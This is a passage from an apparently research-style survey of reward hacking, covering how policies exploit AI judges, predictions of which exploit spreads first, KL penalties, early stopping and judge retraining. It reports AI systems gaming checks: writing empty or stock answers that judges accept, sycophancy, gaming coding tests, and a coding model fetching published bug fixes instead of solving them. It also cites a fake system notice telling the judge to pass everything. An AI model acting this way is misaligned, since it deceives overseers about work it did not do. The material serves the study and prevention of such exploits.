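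They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for the accuracy of their text. At the stronger of two prompt-guidance settings, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.46. Their method reached 0.87 on text and 0.65 on GenEval. In a comparison on 30 prompts, people generally preferred its images for visual quality.

The researchers could measure distance from the surface only in the toy experiment, where they had defined the surface. For real images, they inferred drift from falling scores and visible damage. They also trained on a fixed set of pairs, with no judge scoring new images during training, so the subtitle's phrase "A Root Cause of Reward Hacking" overstates the evidence.

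Drift plausibly explains high-frequency noise, which makes an image unlike anything in the pretraining data. It explains the flat page less well, even though Han and colleagues expect drift to be easy to see with text readers, which they class as judges that ignore whether the whole image is natural. Large lettering on a plain background is an ordinary kind of image that the starting model could probably produce already, and training may only have made it far more common. The near-identical layouts in one of Wang and Pang's runs look more like the loss of variety described in the 2024 proof than like drift.

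## Which flaw a policy finds first, how soon, and whether stopping early avoids it

An AI judge can have dozens of flaws, but a policy usually exploits one at a time. Wang and Pang's image generator first filled its images with plain lettering, and began drawing the cartoon signboard only after a new penalty reduced the reward for blank pages. If developers knew in advance which flaw a policy would exploit, and when, they could repair it or stop training in time.

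### Predicting the first exploit

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues tested whether knowing how often each of these happens is enough to predict, before training starts, which exploit the policy will find first.

They assembled 14 kinds of worthless answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. These included a lone "{", the word "True", random characters and a fake system notice telling the judge to pass everything. They gave one version of each to seven judges as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters and could see the reference answer.

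Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the patterns, so the researchers trained it to write them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some with the worthless answers. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy. They then sampled each version to measure its propensity for each pattern, which is the share of its responses that consisted of that pattern.

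With 256 responses per training step, the exposure of a pattern is the number of rewarded responses it should earn per step at the start:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

One of the later runs, which planted only two patterns, shows how this works.

| Planted answer | Propensity (%) | Expected per step | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." | 2.13 | 5.5 | 61 | 3.3 |
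| "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 0.59 | 1.5 | 90 | 1.4 |

The "theorems" line fooled the judge more easily, but the policy wrote the "algorithms" line 3.6 times as often, so the "algorithms" line had the higher exposure. The policy exploited it from step 60.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2.

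A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a model fine-tuned to check mathematics, judged 97.9 percent of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from judged 93.3 percent correctly, and the policy exploited it in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63 percent of the problems, compared with 13 percent for the original model.

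### How soon it happens

In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern had usually earned a few hundred rewards before it spread, so the pattern that earned them fastest spread first. For the "algorithms" line above, the fitted curve put the start of exploitation at step 82, with a 90 percent window from step 44 to step 153.

Lyu and colleagues recorded such predictions before training six runs with two planted patterns each. They chose pairs in which exposure predicted that one pattern would be exploited first, and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs. Exploitation always began within the predicted window, at 62 to 73 percent of the step given as the central estimate. Each reward makes a pattern more common, so further rewards come faster.

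Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even a judge that accepted every worthless answer would have given the patterns an exposure below 0.03. Extending the fitted curve to that exposure, well outside the data, would put the first exploit at around step 10,000. Other policies have found exploits without planted patterns. The small policy in *AdvJudge-Zero* wrote empty outputs, and Zhao and colleagues' larger policy arrived at "Thought Process:".

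The study's main limitation is the planting. In the main runs, worthless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of one small policy. The particular patterns may also matter less for newer judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85 percent of the problems but almost nothing else on the list, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5 percent. Nobody has tested whether exposure predicts subtler exploits equally well.

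### Hard problems, takeovers and blocked patterns

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easier problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight.

An accepted exploit has a larger advantage on hard problems, as the GRPO arithmetic showed. It also has less competition. GRPO makes a pattern more common, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. A line that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time is far above the average on hard problems (about a fifth) but slightly below it on easy ones (nearly two thirds), where GRPO would make it rarer. (The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may explain some of the contrast.)

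Once one exploit fills most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's own, and only an answer that the judge accepts even more often can become more common. In a second run with the same two planted lines, the "algorithms" line spread at step 50 and the "theorems" line at step 70, and by step 300 the "theorems" line had replaced the "algorithms" line. This didn't happen in the run described earlier because the policy had stopped writing the "theorems" line. In all six runs that had a later exploit, the judge accepted it more often than the first. A flaw with low exposure can therefore still matter in a long run.

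To imitate a patched judge, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright.

- In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, because it had never relied on the blocked one.
- In one run, they blocked the pattern that had previously spread first. The pattern with the next-highest exposure took its place, as predicted.
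- In one run, they again blocked the previous winner, but the prediction failed. The expected successor was the fake system notice. The judge accepted it on 30 percent of problems, barely more than the 26 percent of ordinary answers it accepted, so the notice gained nothing. The "algorithms" line, third in exposure, spread instead.

Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. Blocking the flaw exploited earlier delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, even though the rule caught every instance of the blocked pattern. A developer who repairs the most glaring flaw may therefore choose one the policy would never have used, and even repairing the right one gains little time if another flaw has similar exposure.

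### Flaws that work on every prompt

Exposure does not measure whether the same wrong answer works on many prompts or only one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using 64 multiplication problems and a network of about 100,000 parameters. The judge was a simple program that accepted the right product and one wrong number for each problem. Its false-positive rate stayed the same while the researchers varied how many problems shared a wrong number.

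At the start, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. GRPO reduced that share by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong number, but increased it by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one.

This happens because all the problems train the same weights. Accepting a wrong number on one problem tends to make that number more likely on all of them, and rejecting it tends to make it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered how many problems shared a wrong answer.

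They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker. After training, accuracy was 98.7 percent when the repair removed the shared wrong number and 90.9 percent when it removed the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The network is tiny and the researchers planted its errors, but the result would help explain why stock phrases such as "Thought process:", which can be given as the answer to any question, make such successful exploits.

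### Ordinary mistakes that become exploits

By the same logic, a one-off calculation error should disappear, because it applies to only one problem. But a policy can also learn a general way of making wrong solutions look right.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without planting any flaws. He used eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four runs for each. The judges saw no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

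The judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers to 200 test problems in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded this. Accuracy on those problems did not detectably improve in any of the 12. The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which began at 33 percent accuracy, were:

| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted at the start (%) | Answers accepted at step 150 (%) | Accuracy at step 150 (%) |
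|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68 | 100 | 9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62 | 100 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59 | 94 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60 | 88 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57 | 91 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47 | 58 | 33 |

(AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.)

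Wang tested whether the judges were the cause by repeating the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so 150 steps may have been too few for it.

The accepted wrong answers were fluently written. The wrong sum mentioned earlier came from the larger policy at step 57: "5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31 pictures." The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored that solution 0.82 out of 1. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 accepted answers. The first error was an incorrect setup of the problem in 127 of them, a miscalculation in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

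Such mistakes have high exposure even when nobody plants them, because a weak policy makes them often. When the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about 24 percent of its early answers were right. At the threshold Wang used, the judge accepted 80 percent of right answers and 26.5 percent of wrong ones. At these rates, a step of 64 answers would contain about 12 accepted right answers and 13 accepted wrong ones.

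Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of the possible rise in the false-positive rate that had occurred by steps 101 to 150. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 16 to 47 percent, which is 31 of a possible 84 points, or a depth of 0.37. Judges with a higher AUC were generally hacked less deeply (correlation −0.69), as was the larger judge within each family. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since OLMo-2-7B, which is about the same size as that Qwen judge, reached 0.85. Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC, but a test on three new judges was inconclusive.

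Wang tested whether wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted would also fool Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used to train the policies that wrote them. Answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it, but those learned against the two larger ones fooled it to some extent.

Wang mainly asked whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. One comparison favours the judge's own ability. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet the smaller policy reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, partly because Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC, so the two measures largely move together. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems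 about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the policies they train.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents exploits or delays them

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected quality in much the same way as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. If the penalty does act like early stopping, it only delays the exploit.

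A formula in *GARDO* (2025) gives the result of training with a penalty, provided training reaches the best possible trade-off between score and drift. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt,

final odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

where β is the penalty coefficient. Suppose the judge gives an exploit 1 and an honest but failed attempt 0. With the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion. With β at 0.3 the factor is still 28. An ordinary penalty therefore cannot stop the policy from preferring the exploit to an honest failure. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, the penalty does not depend on which answers are correct.

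But if the judge gives both answers the same score, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If correct answers start out 20 times as common as an accepted exploit, they stay 20 times as common. This protects the policy on problems it can already solve, but not on those it rarely answers correctly at the start.

Preserving the starting odds can also lower accuracy. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, training without a penalty suppressed the scattered wrong numbers. A penalty of 0.3 brought them back to their starting share of the accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

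Penalties have worked poorly for text. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 did not keep Zhao and colleagues' policy from failing, and none of the four penalty strengths tried against the largest non-reasoning judge kept gold scores from falling.

The evidence from images is divided. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on GenEval, the detector-based benchmark. The generators often drew the right objects but left out the background. A KL penalty slowed this, but runs with and without it looked similar once they reached similar scores. The researchers conclude that the penalty "primarily changes the optimization timescale", but they base this on looking at the images and give no measurements.

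Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Flow-GRPO*, and they did measure image quality. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the two generators that Liang and colleagues used.

| Training | Task score | DeQA (image quality) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.63 GenEval, 0.59 text | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
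| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

Here the penalty produced much better images at the same task score, so it did more than slow training down. When PickScore was the judge, the penalty made little difference to quality but kept the generator from settling into a single style. The drawbacks were longer training and occasional hacking on some prompts. Liu and colleagues tuned the coefficient to keep the drift small throughout, which may be why their results differ from those of Liang and colleagues.

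Two later studies also support using a penalty. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.01 improved most of the other quality scores when GenEval was the training judge. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty reduced early hacking of preference models without lowering any final score.

All of these quality scores come from other AI judges. DeQA did no better than guessing in Hong and colleagues' test with warped objects and extra limbs, so a good DeQA score does not rule out such defects. Still, the measured results are better with a penalty, and the formula offers a possible reason it might work better here than with text. A detector that counts giraffes may give the same score to a full scene and to giraffes on a blank background. The penalty then preserves the starting model's tendency to produce full scenes. It helps much less when the judge scores the exploit higher,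 as when it accepts "Solution" and rejects an honest attempt.

A penalty can also be too restrictive when it always measures drift from the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically resets the reference to the current policy, which worked better than keeping the original reference and gradually lowering the penalty's coefficient.

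### What early stopping needs

To stop early, developers can save regular checkpoints and keep the one that does best on a gold check, such as a hidden judge.

Stopping early can also help only if the policy has improved. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, quality peaked at step 200, so stopping there would have kept the quarter of the gain that later training lost. In Wang's arithmetic runs, the best average gain for any pair at any checkpoint was 3.7 points. The standard error of a test on 200 problems is about 3.4 points, and Wang tested each pair 20 to 25 times, so the best checkpoint may have scored highest by chance.

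Stopping at the first sign of hacking may be too early. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the policy's accuracy on its training answers peaked after hacking had reached a depth of 0.3. In the four pairs that Wang checked at step 50, however, most of the early rise in accuracy came from the policy giving its most likely answer more often when sampling at random. Those most likely answers were hardly more accurate than before.

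Checks need to be frequent, since in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs a second exploit began to spread within 20 steps of the first. Developers could use an audit of exposure to decide when to start looking. They should start at the early end of the predicted window, because in all six two-pattern runs the exploit had spread before the central estimate.

Stopping early also gives up some of the useful training. In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on PickScore for 200 rounds. Stopping at round 160 instead raised a detector's realism score from 0.240 to 0.259 but lowered the PickScore reward from 0.905 to 0.898. Training had made the generator take overly large steps from noise to image, which led to harsh contrast and oversharpened edges. When the researchers penalised only this excess, realism reached 0.274 and the reward 0.910 after the full 200 rounds.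 The targeted penalty therefore did better than stopping early on both scores, at least for a fault they had already identified.

Liang and colleagues also added a second training judge, HPS, to GenEval. This brought back richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so they continue to recommend early stopping.

None of this helps if the gold check has the same flaw as the training judge. When models learned to invent usage policies, their gold scores went up, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have kept the exploit.

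## Whether retraining the judge closes the flaws

When a judge accepts an exploit, developers can collect examples of it, label them as bad and train the judge until it rejects them. They can do this once before the policy starts training, between rounds of training, or continuously while the policy learns.

The labels used to retrain a judge have to come from outside that judge. Suppose a judge gives the bare word "Solution" a 90 percent chance of being a correct answer. If its own estimate is used to label the word as correct, training pushes the 90 percent towards 100 and makes the flaw worse. Researchers have instead taken labels from people, stronger models, and simple rules, such as the rule that an opening sentence is never a complete answer.

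### Repairing a judge once

Zhao and colleagues used that rule. They began with 160,000 answers graded by Qwen2.5-72B, which an earlier project had used to train a specialised judge called Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they asked GPT-4o-mini for a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence. A typical one states that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to produce judges they call Master-RMs.

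The smaller Master-RM has the same base model as Multi-sub RM, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the extra sentences. The table shows how often each judge accepted an empty reply on NaturalReasoning, the question set on which Multi-sub RM performed worst.

| Reply | Multi-sub RM (%) | Master-RM, 7 billion (%) | Master-RM, 32 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
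| Full stop | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Comma | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Colon | 11.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of these replies appeared among the 20,000 sentences, so the retraining also worked on new openers and even on punctuation. The smaller judge's verdicts on 500 ordinary answers agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90), so retraining did not make it too strict. However, the larger Master-RM accepted full stops and commas more often than Multi-sub RM did.

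The rule only helps with obviously empty answers. All other labels still came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had accepted "Solution" in the failed run, so any fluent wrong solution it accepted entered the training data as correct. Li and colleagues' runs against general-verifier also showed that a low false-positive rate on a fixed list of replies is weak evidence of how a judge will hold up during training.

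A policy can explore more replies than a list of ten contains. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a policy, the Hacker, to find flaws in a frozen reward model. The exploits they looked for were sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding, and gaming the tests in coding tasks.

In one set of runs, the researchers retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's outputs and then trained an ordinary policy against the retrained model. In the other, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a second model, the Auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker received a higher reward if it also fooled the Auditor, and the Auditor kept learning from the Hacker's latest successes and a store of older ones.

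To label the Hacker's answers without asking people, they compared each one with a pair of existing answers to the same prompt, one preferred by annotators and one rejected:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 0.5, the preferred one 0.7 and the Hacker's 0.9, G is 1. The suspicion is then 0.8 if C is 0.2, but only 0.1 if C is 0.9. The outside information comes from the annotators' original choices.

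The finished Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, and the training software multiplies the reward by that probability raised to a power, usually 2. On a set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With a power of 2, an answer with the genuine average keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with the exploit average keeps 4 percent. The reward model alone scored the two groups almost the same, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89.

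The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Frozen reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Frozen reward model with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 |

A single round of retraining removed about three quarters of the rise in sycophancy and just under half of the rise in test gaming, but it also reduced helpfulness somewhat. The Auditor did better on every measure. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is because a policy can eventually get round a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor's weights are also frozen while the ordinary policy trains, so its better results are not evidence for continued retraining. The comparison suggests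 that the Hacker's outputs are more useful for training a separate detector than for correcting the reward model.

A repair mainly fixes the flaws it was trained on. With Llama-2-7B, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one whose training included test gaming reduced it to 19.6 percent.

### Retraining between rounds

A one-off repair cannot draw on what the policy writes after further training. Retraining between rounds can, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested it most systematically. Each round had four steps:

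1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human annotators, picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new judge on these choices, always starting from the same weights.
4. They trained the policy against the new judge for 6,000 steps with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, and a very small KL penalty.

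The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every set-up. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the judges had 70 million. Before each round, they had to decide which data to give the new judge, whether to use the older judges as well, and where to restart the policy.

| Decision | Option | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All pairs from every round | Highest gold scores |
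| Data | 1,000 pairs sampled equally from all rounds | Slightly better than the newest pairs alone |
| Data | The newest 1,000 pairs | Much better than a single round |
| Judge | The newest judge | As good as averaging, and cheaper |
| Judge | Average of all judges' scores, or one judge with averaged weights | No clear gain with the smallest judges |
| Policy | Back to the starting model | Most reliable |
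| Policy | Part of the way back | Steady improvement, but badly hacked runs did not recover |
| Policy | Continue from the last round | Failed to recover |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence with every method of choosing the data, provided the policy had restarted from the starting model.

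Pooling all the data gave the judge 4,000 pairs by the fourth round, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels make a judge harder to over-optimise. But the judge trained only on the newest pairs was trained on no more pairs than the first judge and still led to much better policies, so fresh examples helped in their own right. Keeping old pairs helped too, and the best results came from keeping far more than the 10 percent that *DeepSeekMath* mixed in.

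The choice of starting policy for each round mattered as much. When the researchers continued training the last policy, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although the judge had new data each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety. A policy that writes almost nothing but an exploit gives the repaired judge few better answers to reward. Starting over avoids this problem but discards any good behaviour the policy learned in earlier rounds.

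Averaging the policy's weights from before and after a round takes the policy part of the way back to its earlier state. This worked better with judges of 160 million parameters than with the smallest ones. Combining judges also helped more when the judges were larger. Using either their average score or their lowest score then gave results close to those from pooling all the data.

The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every set-up. Even in the last round, the judge's scores drifted away from the gold model's again once the policy had moved far enough. There is also no theoretical guarantee that further rounds would remove the rest. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge only if a small change in the judge causes a small change in what the policy writes, which reinforcement learning does not ensure.

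The models are tiny by current standards, and the labels are cleaner than any a developer could buy. The same 7-billion-parameter model labelled the answers and measured the results, so the judge was trained and tested against the same standard.

*HPSv3++* (2026) tests a similar approach on image generators, using real human labels. It starts from HPSv3, a preference model trained mostly on the output of older generators. Annotators compared images from a newer generator, Qwen-Image, for how well they followed the prompt and how good they looked, which gave 212,000 labelled pairs after filtering. The researchers retrained the judge on these pairs and used it to train two other generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They saved images from six points in those training runs and retrained the judge again.

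The second retraining rewarded the judge for spreading its scores more widely among images for the same prompt, and for ranking images from stronger generators above those from weaker ones. It still used some of the human labels, but nobody labelled the images from the training runs. The finished judge takes the training step as an input and spreads its scores more widely at later steps, but its weights no longer change.

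A wider spread of scores helps only if the judge also ranks the images more accurately. If the judge only doubled the distance of every score from the group's average, GRPO would divide by twice the standard deviation and the advantages would stay the same. In the second retraining, the judge's accuracy on a test of human preferences rose from 76.5 to 86.7 percent.

Twelve people then compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image, one trained on HPSv3 and one on the new judge, for 100 prompts. They preferred the version trained on the new judge 77.5 percent of the time. The new judge also had a newer base model and the extra human labels, so this result does not show how much learning from training runs helped.

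The automatic scores after 500 steps were mixed:

| Generator | GenEval, start | GenEval, HPSv3 | GenEval, HPSv3++ | CLIPScore, HPSv3 | CLIPScore, HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.276 | 0.261 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.903 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| SDXL | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

The new judge stopped FLUX.1-dev from becoming less accurate at drawing the requested objects, but it only slowed the loss of accuracy in SDXL. CLIPScore, which estimates how well the whole image matches its prompt, ended lower with the new judge than with HPSv3 for two of the three generators. For FLUX.1-dev with the new judge, CLIPScore fell from its starting value of 0.271 by about three times as much as it did with HPSv3.

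*HPSv3++* acknowledges that both judges became more prone to hacking under aggressive training settings, and that the visible difference between them was smaller under milder settings. It adds that exploits such as subtle structural errors and highly repetitive patterns may remain. The cartoon signboard that Wang and Pang's generator reused across prompts was an exploit of the repetitive kind.

### Retraining alongside the policy

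Human labelling is too slow for updates in the middle of training, so methods that retrain the judge continuously label examples by rule. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a set of reference images as good and the generator's own images as bad. They used their method, Adv-GRPO, to train Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the judge and eight reference images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator.

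Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the reference images, the software took this as a sign of hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder. With scores expressed as numbers between 0 and 1, it minimised

loss = −average of log(score of a reference image) − average of log(1 − score of a generated image)

Suppose the judge gives a reference image 0.6 and a generated one 0.8. The loss is 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12, mostly from the high score for the generated image. If retraining changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.51 = 0.73. The generator then has to find a different way to raise its reward.

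Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts. In 70 percent of comparisons, they preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images to that of images from a generator trained on frozen PickScore. Retraining the judge barely lowered the final PickScore, which rose from 21.70 before training to 22.78 with Adv-GRPO and 22.82 with the frozen judge. With a KL penalty, it reached only 21.84. Adv-GRPO's images were more attractive than the generator's images from before this training but had more flaws, so retraining the judge reduced the damage from PickScore without removing it.

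In a second version, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with DINO, a vision model trained without preference labels. They added a small scoring layer and updated it ten times for every update of the generator. Evaluators preferred this version to the untrained generator on quality, attractiveness and match to the prompt. They also preferred it on quality in 66.3 percent of comparisons with a generator trained on a fixed score, which was DINO's estimate of how similar an image was to the references. The comparison with the fixed score is a closer test of retraining because both generators were trained using DINO and reference images, although their scores were also computed differently.

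The paper's most striking result, an 85.3 percent preference for attractiveness after training on lettering, is not evidence for retraining. A text reader follows a fixed rule, so the researchers could not retrain it this way. They combined its score with a fixed measure of similarity to a reference image:

reward = λ × text score + (1 − λ) × similarity to the reference image

where λ sets the balance between the two.

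A drawback of the labelling rule is that it cannot distinguish a generator that exploits the judge's flaws from one whose images are actually better than the references, and it would retrain the judge against both. The judge learns to score images by their resemblance to the references. When the researchers used anime or science-fiction images as references, the generator adopted those styles. This is useful for changing a style, but it means that the references, including any defects they have, become the standard.

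*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) applied the same idea to a model that plays chords under a live melody. Frozen judges scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers added a discriminator, a judge that learns during training to tell the model's chords from those in human compositions. It gives each sequence a probability D of being human-composed, and the model earns a bonus of −log(1 − D).

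Updating a judge during training can make learning unstable. If the discriminator improves too quickly, it rejects everything and the policy gets no signal about which changes would help. Every update also changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. The researchers therefore updated the discriminator once every five policy updates for the first 200, and after that only when the recent average bonus exceeded 1. For a single sequence, a bonus of 1 means that the discriminator assigns about a 63 percent probability that it is human. In the last 800 policy updates, the discriminator changed only 27 times, so even this judge was frozen for most of the run.

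On test melodies, the discriminator raised the diversity score from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of human compositions. The share of melody notes that belonged to the chord being played rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.7 percent. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new model higher than an earlier one for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had, but the discriminator was not the only difference between the two models.

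The discriminator could not prevent exploits by itself. The policy also received fixed penalties for silence, repetition, stopping early and breaking the notation. When Wu and colleagues removed all four, the policy wrote sequences that were not valid chord notation, even though the discriminator was still learning. Restoring only the penalty for invalid notation brought back valid chords. The discriminator may have failed to prevent the invalid sequences because its bonus can never fall below zero. A sequence it classifies as fake gets no bonus, but the frozen judges may still reward it.

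### Audits during a large training run

These experiments all use fairly small models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes Xiaomi's defences for a model of about a trillion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning mainly on coding tasks. Tests provide most of the reward on those tasks, and the usual exploit was to find the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. In one case, the model was meant to fix an import error in the testing tool pytest, but it installed a newer version and read the corrected source code.

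Before training, Xiaomi had a separate AI agent look for such shortcuts in every task. Engineers removed the leaked files or blocked the network access the agent had used, then ran it again. Each round exposed more weaknesses, including many that had never appeared in training. The team continued until the agent could not find an exploit in any environment.

The policy still cheated during the final run. Xiaomi regularly audited the policy's work and used the findings to repair the tasks. On coding tasks, a language model compared groups of attempts and set the reward for every confirmed cheat to zero. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the run.

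That figure counts only the hacks that the grader detected and confirmed, so an exploit it missed would count as honest work. Each training step contained about 25,000 attempts, so 2 percent would still be about 500 per step. *MiMo-V2.6* also repaired tasks rather than retraining a judge. Its audits changed what the policy could access, but the grader still judged attempts in the same way. The paper does show that continued checking is practical on a large run. All grading together took 12.7 percent of the reinforcement learning budget for the largest model.

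### Whether the exploit moves elsewhere

The main objection to retraining is that the policy will find another flaw. In the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had spread first, another spread 10 to 20 steps later. Xiaomi's agent kept finding new shortcuts after each clean-up, and the music policy began producing invalid notation when the judges were the only check on it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* also found that retraining a reward model on known exploits did not stop the hacking.

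Supporters of retraining can reply that the next exploit may be rarer or less harmful. There is some reason to expect it to be rarer, because removing the flaw with the highest exposure leaves flaws whose exploits should take longer to spread. By Lyu and colleagues' rule of thumb, an exploit with an exposure of 3.3 starts to spread at about step 85, and one with an exposure of 1.4 at about step 200. The time a repair gains depends on the gap between the first flaw and the second, which was small in the blocked runs.

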